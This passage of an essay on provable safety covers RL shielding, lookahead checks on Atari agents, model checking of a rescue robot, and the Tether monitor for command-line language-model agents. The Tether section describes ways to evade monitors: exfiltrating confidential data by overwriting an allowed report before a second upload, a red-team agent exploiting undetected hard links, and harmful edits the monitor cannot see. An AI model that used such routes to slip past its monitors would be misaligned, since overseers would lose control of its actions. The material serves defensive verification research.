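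Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the theorem is better evidence for the guarantee than these tests. The need for a simulator is a bigger limitation. Developers can't sample a dangerous action thousands of times on a real bridge with people on it, as they can in a simulator, and errors in the simulator can make the shield wrong about which actions are safe.

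### The cost of computation

The time needed to solve a safety game is proportional to the game's size, but that size grows quickly with each new feature. On a map of 100 fields, the robot alone has 100 possible positions. With one person on the map there are 10,000 combinations of positions, and with four people there are 10 billion. Each further yes-or-no fact, such as whether a gate is open, doubles the total.

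Leaving out features that don't affect safety makes the model smaller. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones. A designer may therefore have to choose between a detailed model that is too large to solve and a coarse one that makes the shield too cautious.

Shielding is much harder when the agent can't observe the whole state, because the shield has to consider every set of states the agent might be in. With 20 states there are more than a million such sets, and each further state doubles the number. Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, note that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent with limited observations can satisfy a temporal logic specification. An algorithm does exist if the agent only has to avoid bad states with certainty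 and reach a goal with probability 1, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially. Modern solvers are often much faster in practice. Designers can also settle for a shield that permits only some of the safe actions, which is easier to compute.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A shield can avoid computing the whole game by checking only the near future. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) tried this on Atari 2600 games in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. They had no model of the games' rules, which were hidden inside the emulator, the program that imitates the console. The console's 128 bytes of memory can also be in more than 10<sup>308</sup> states, far too many to list.

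One study tested leading agents on 31 games against 42 safety properties, such as "don't lose a life" and "don't walk out of bounds". Every agent violated 24 of the properties, more than half, and only four held for all the agents.

Giacobbe and colleagues' shield ran the emulator forward from the current state, tried every sequence of moves for a few steps and blocked any action that could lead to a violation in that time. With the shield, all the agents satisfied every "shallow" property, meaning one whose violation a player can still prevent shortly before it would happen. In the game Assault, for example, a gun overheats if the player fires too often, and the player can prevent this by not taking the next shot. Their full paper reports that looking three steps ahead was enough for these properties.

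Looking three steps ahead isn't enough for bowling, because when the ball misses all the pins, the player made the mistake hundreds of frames earlier. Looking further ahead soon becomes impractical. An Atari player has 18 possible actions at each step, which gives 5,832 sequences of three actions and about 3.6 trillion sequences of ten. A proof that nothing bad can happen in the next three steps also doesn't rule out that the agent is about to enter a state it can't escape, such as when a car brakes too late to stop before a cliff.

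*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes an agent that learns a model of the game and learns to estimate dangers beyond the steps it simulates. This lets it look further ahead without trying every combination, but it replaces the 2021 shield's exact check with a bound on the probability of predicting a violation correctly. The 2021 check was exact only because the emulator was the game itself, and a robot has no exact simulator of a street.

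### Model checking a rescue

Formal methods can also check the reasoning of a robot that steps in to protect people. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the consequence engine in Java and applied a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system. The engine had controlled real robots in an arena, but a model checker needs a finite number of states, so the researchers replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the center, one robot and two people. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50 percent chance of moving toward the hole.

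The model checker proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because a person did fall in during some runs where the hole lay between them and the robot. The robot could travel only in a straight line, so it could not go around the hole.

Dennis and colleagues then proved a weaker property for each of the two people:

*If the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen into the hole.*

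This is a useful result about the robot's decisions, but its two conditions exclude anyone whose danger the robot fails to detect and anyone it can't reach. The property also refers to the robot's beliefs, which matched the facts in the simulation but might not in an arena with faulty sensors.

The property held for both people partly by luck. If both were in danger at once, the robot might have had to abandon one of them while a safe path to that person existed. This never happened, because the robot always moved to the same corner first, and the hole then cut it off from the second person. Dennis and colleagues point out that the result could have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

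They also wrote properties for how the engine compares actions. One is that the engine selects an action it predicts will end with a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every alternative. A proof of such a property would not show that the predictions are accurate, because the property concerns only how the engine uses them.

### Proving the enforcing code

Even a correct rule set fails if the software applies it incorrectly. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for language-model agents that type commands into a computer. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records what the command does, translates this into abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the rules. It makes the changes permanent only if the rules permit every action.

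Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. It uploads the report, overwrites the report with a copy of the inventory, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second because the "sensitive" label moved to the report with the copied data.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The same definitions serve as the running monitor and as the subject of the proofs, so nobody has to translate the proved rules into separate code. They proved four general properties:

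- Adding a permissive rule never cancels an existing refusal.
- No other rule can bypass a rule set that the designer has marked as required.
- The order in which the designer lists the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action does not change the monitor's record of labels and privileges.

They also proved seven statements about the rule set they tested, for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's working memory. The monitor ranks data as public, internal, sensitive or secret, and labels the agent's memory with the highest rank it has taken in. If this label starts at "sensitive" or lower, it can reach "secret" only if the agent reads or receives secret data. The rules forbid both, so the label is still "sensitive" or lower after one action. The same argument applies to every later action.

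These proofs cover only abstract actions. They do not cover the translation from real commands, the operating system, or the tools that record what each command does. If Tether failed to detect a copy, the copy would not get the label, and the monitor could apply its rules correctly to a false record. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating many sequences of file operations and comparing the results with the known answers. They also had another agent attack the system. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as they fixed faults such as the failure to detect hard links, which give a file a second name.

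On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7 percent of 1,590 harmless runs. A monitor based on a language model caught 91.6 percent of the same attacks and stopped 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. But Sistla and colleagues refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether might do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

The scope also leaves out runs that depend on what the content means, which made up between 22 and 28 percent of the runs the researchers could replay. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a program can insert a harmful instruction, and the edit will look like any other. Tether also enforces only safety properties, so it can't make an agent finish its work.

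### Proving a ban and proving a duty

"Collision" is much easier to define formally than "noncombatant" or "harm". A program can test for a collision using positions and speeds. Whether someone is a noncombatant depends on their role and on what they are doing. Arkin's governor replaces this question with a threshold for certainty, so a proof could show that the robot never attacks when its certainty is below the threshold, but not that its targets are soldiers. Defining harm also requires deciding what would have happened otherwise and which injuries count.

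The same difference separates rules about the machine's own motion from duties to prevent harm:

| What the proof needs to cover | "Stand still before any contact" | "Reach every drowning person in time" |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The distance to each object, whatever it is | Who is in the water and in danger |
| The robot | Its speed, braking and reaction time | Its route and its ability to pull people out |
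| Other people | Their top speed | How long they can survive, and whether anyone will block the way |
| Several people at once | The same condition for each of them | Whether the robot can reach them all |

The braking conditions for the first rule can be written as two formulas. The second rule may have no proof if the bridge can stay occupied.

With a ban, a designer who is unsure can also err on the safe side. A robot that treats every unknown object as a person will be slow, but it will still obey the ban. A duty to rescue doesn't allow this, because a robot that treats every floating object as a drowning person may be retrieving a log when someone falls in.

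Carr and colleagues prove a similar result for models. A shield that only has to avoid bad states stays correct even if its model includes events that can't really happen. For a shield that also has to bring the agent to a goal, they require a model that includes exactly the events that can happen. Suppose the model allows that a person on the bridge may step aside, but the person is actually stuck. The robot may then wait forever for the path to clear, pushing nobody but never reaching the swimmer.

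None of this makes a drowning less important than a push, but it does affect how a designer can combine the two rules. A robot could have a proven ban on pushing people and an unproven rescue planner, with every step of a rescue checked against the ban. If the planner could override the ban, the guarantee against pushing would depend on how the planner assessed who was drowning. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to let the ban override the planner. The robot at the bridge would then wait while the swimmer drowned, as it should under the doctrine of doing and allowing, but the reason would be what engineers can prove.
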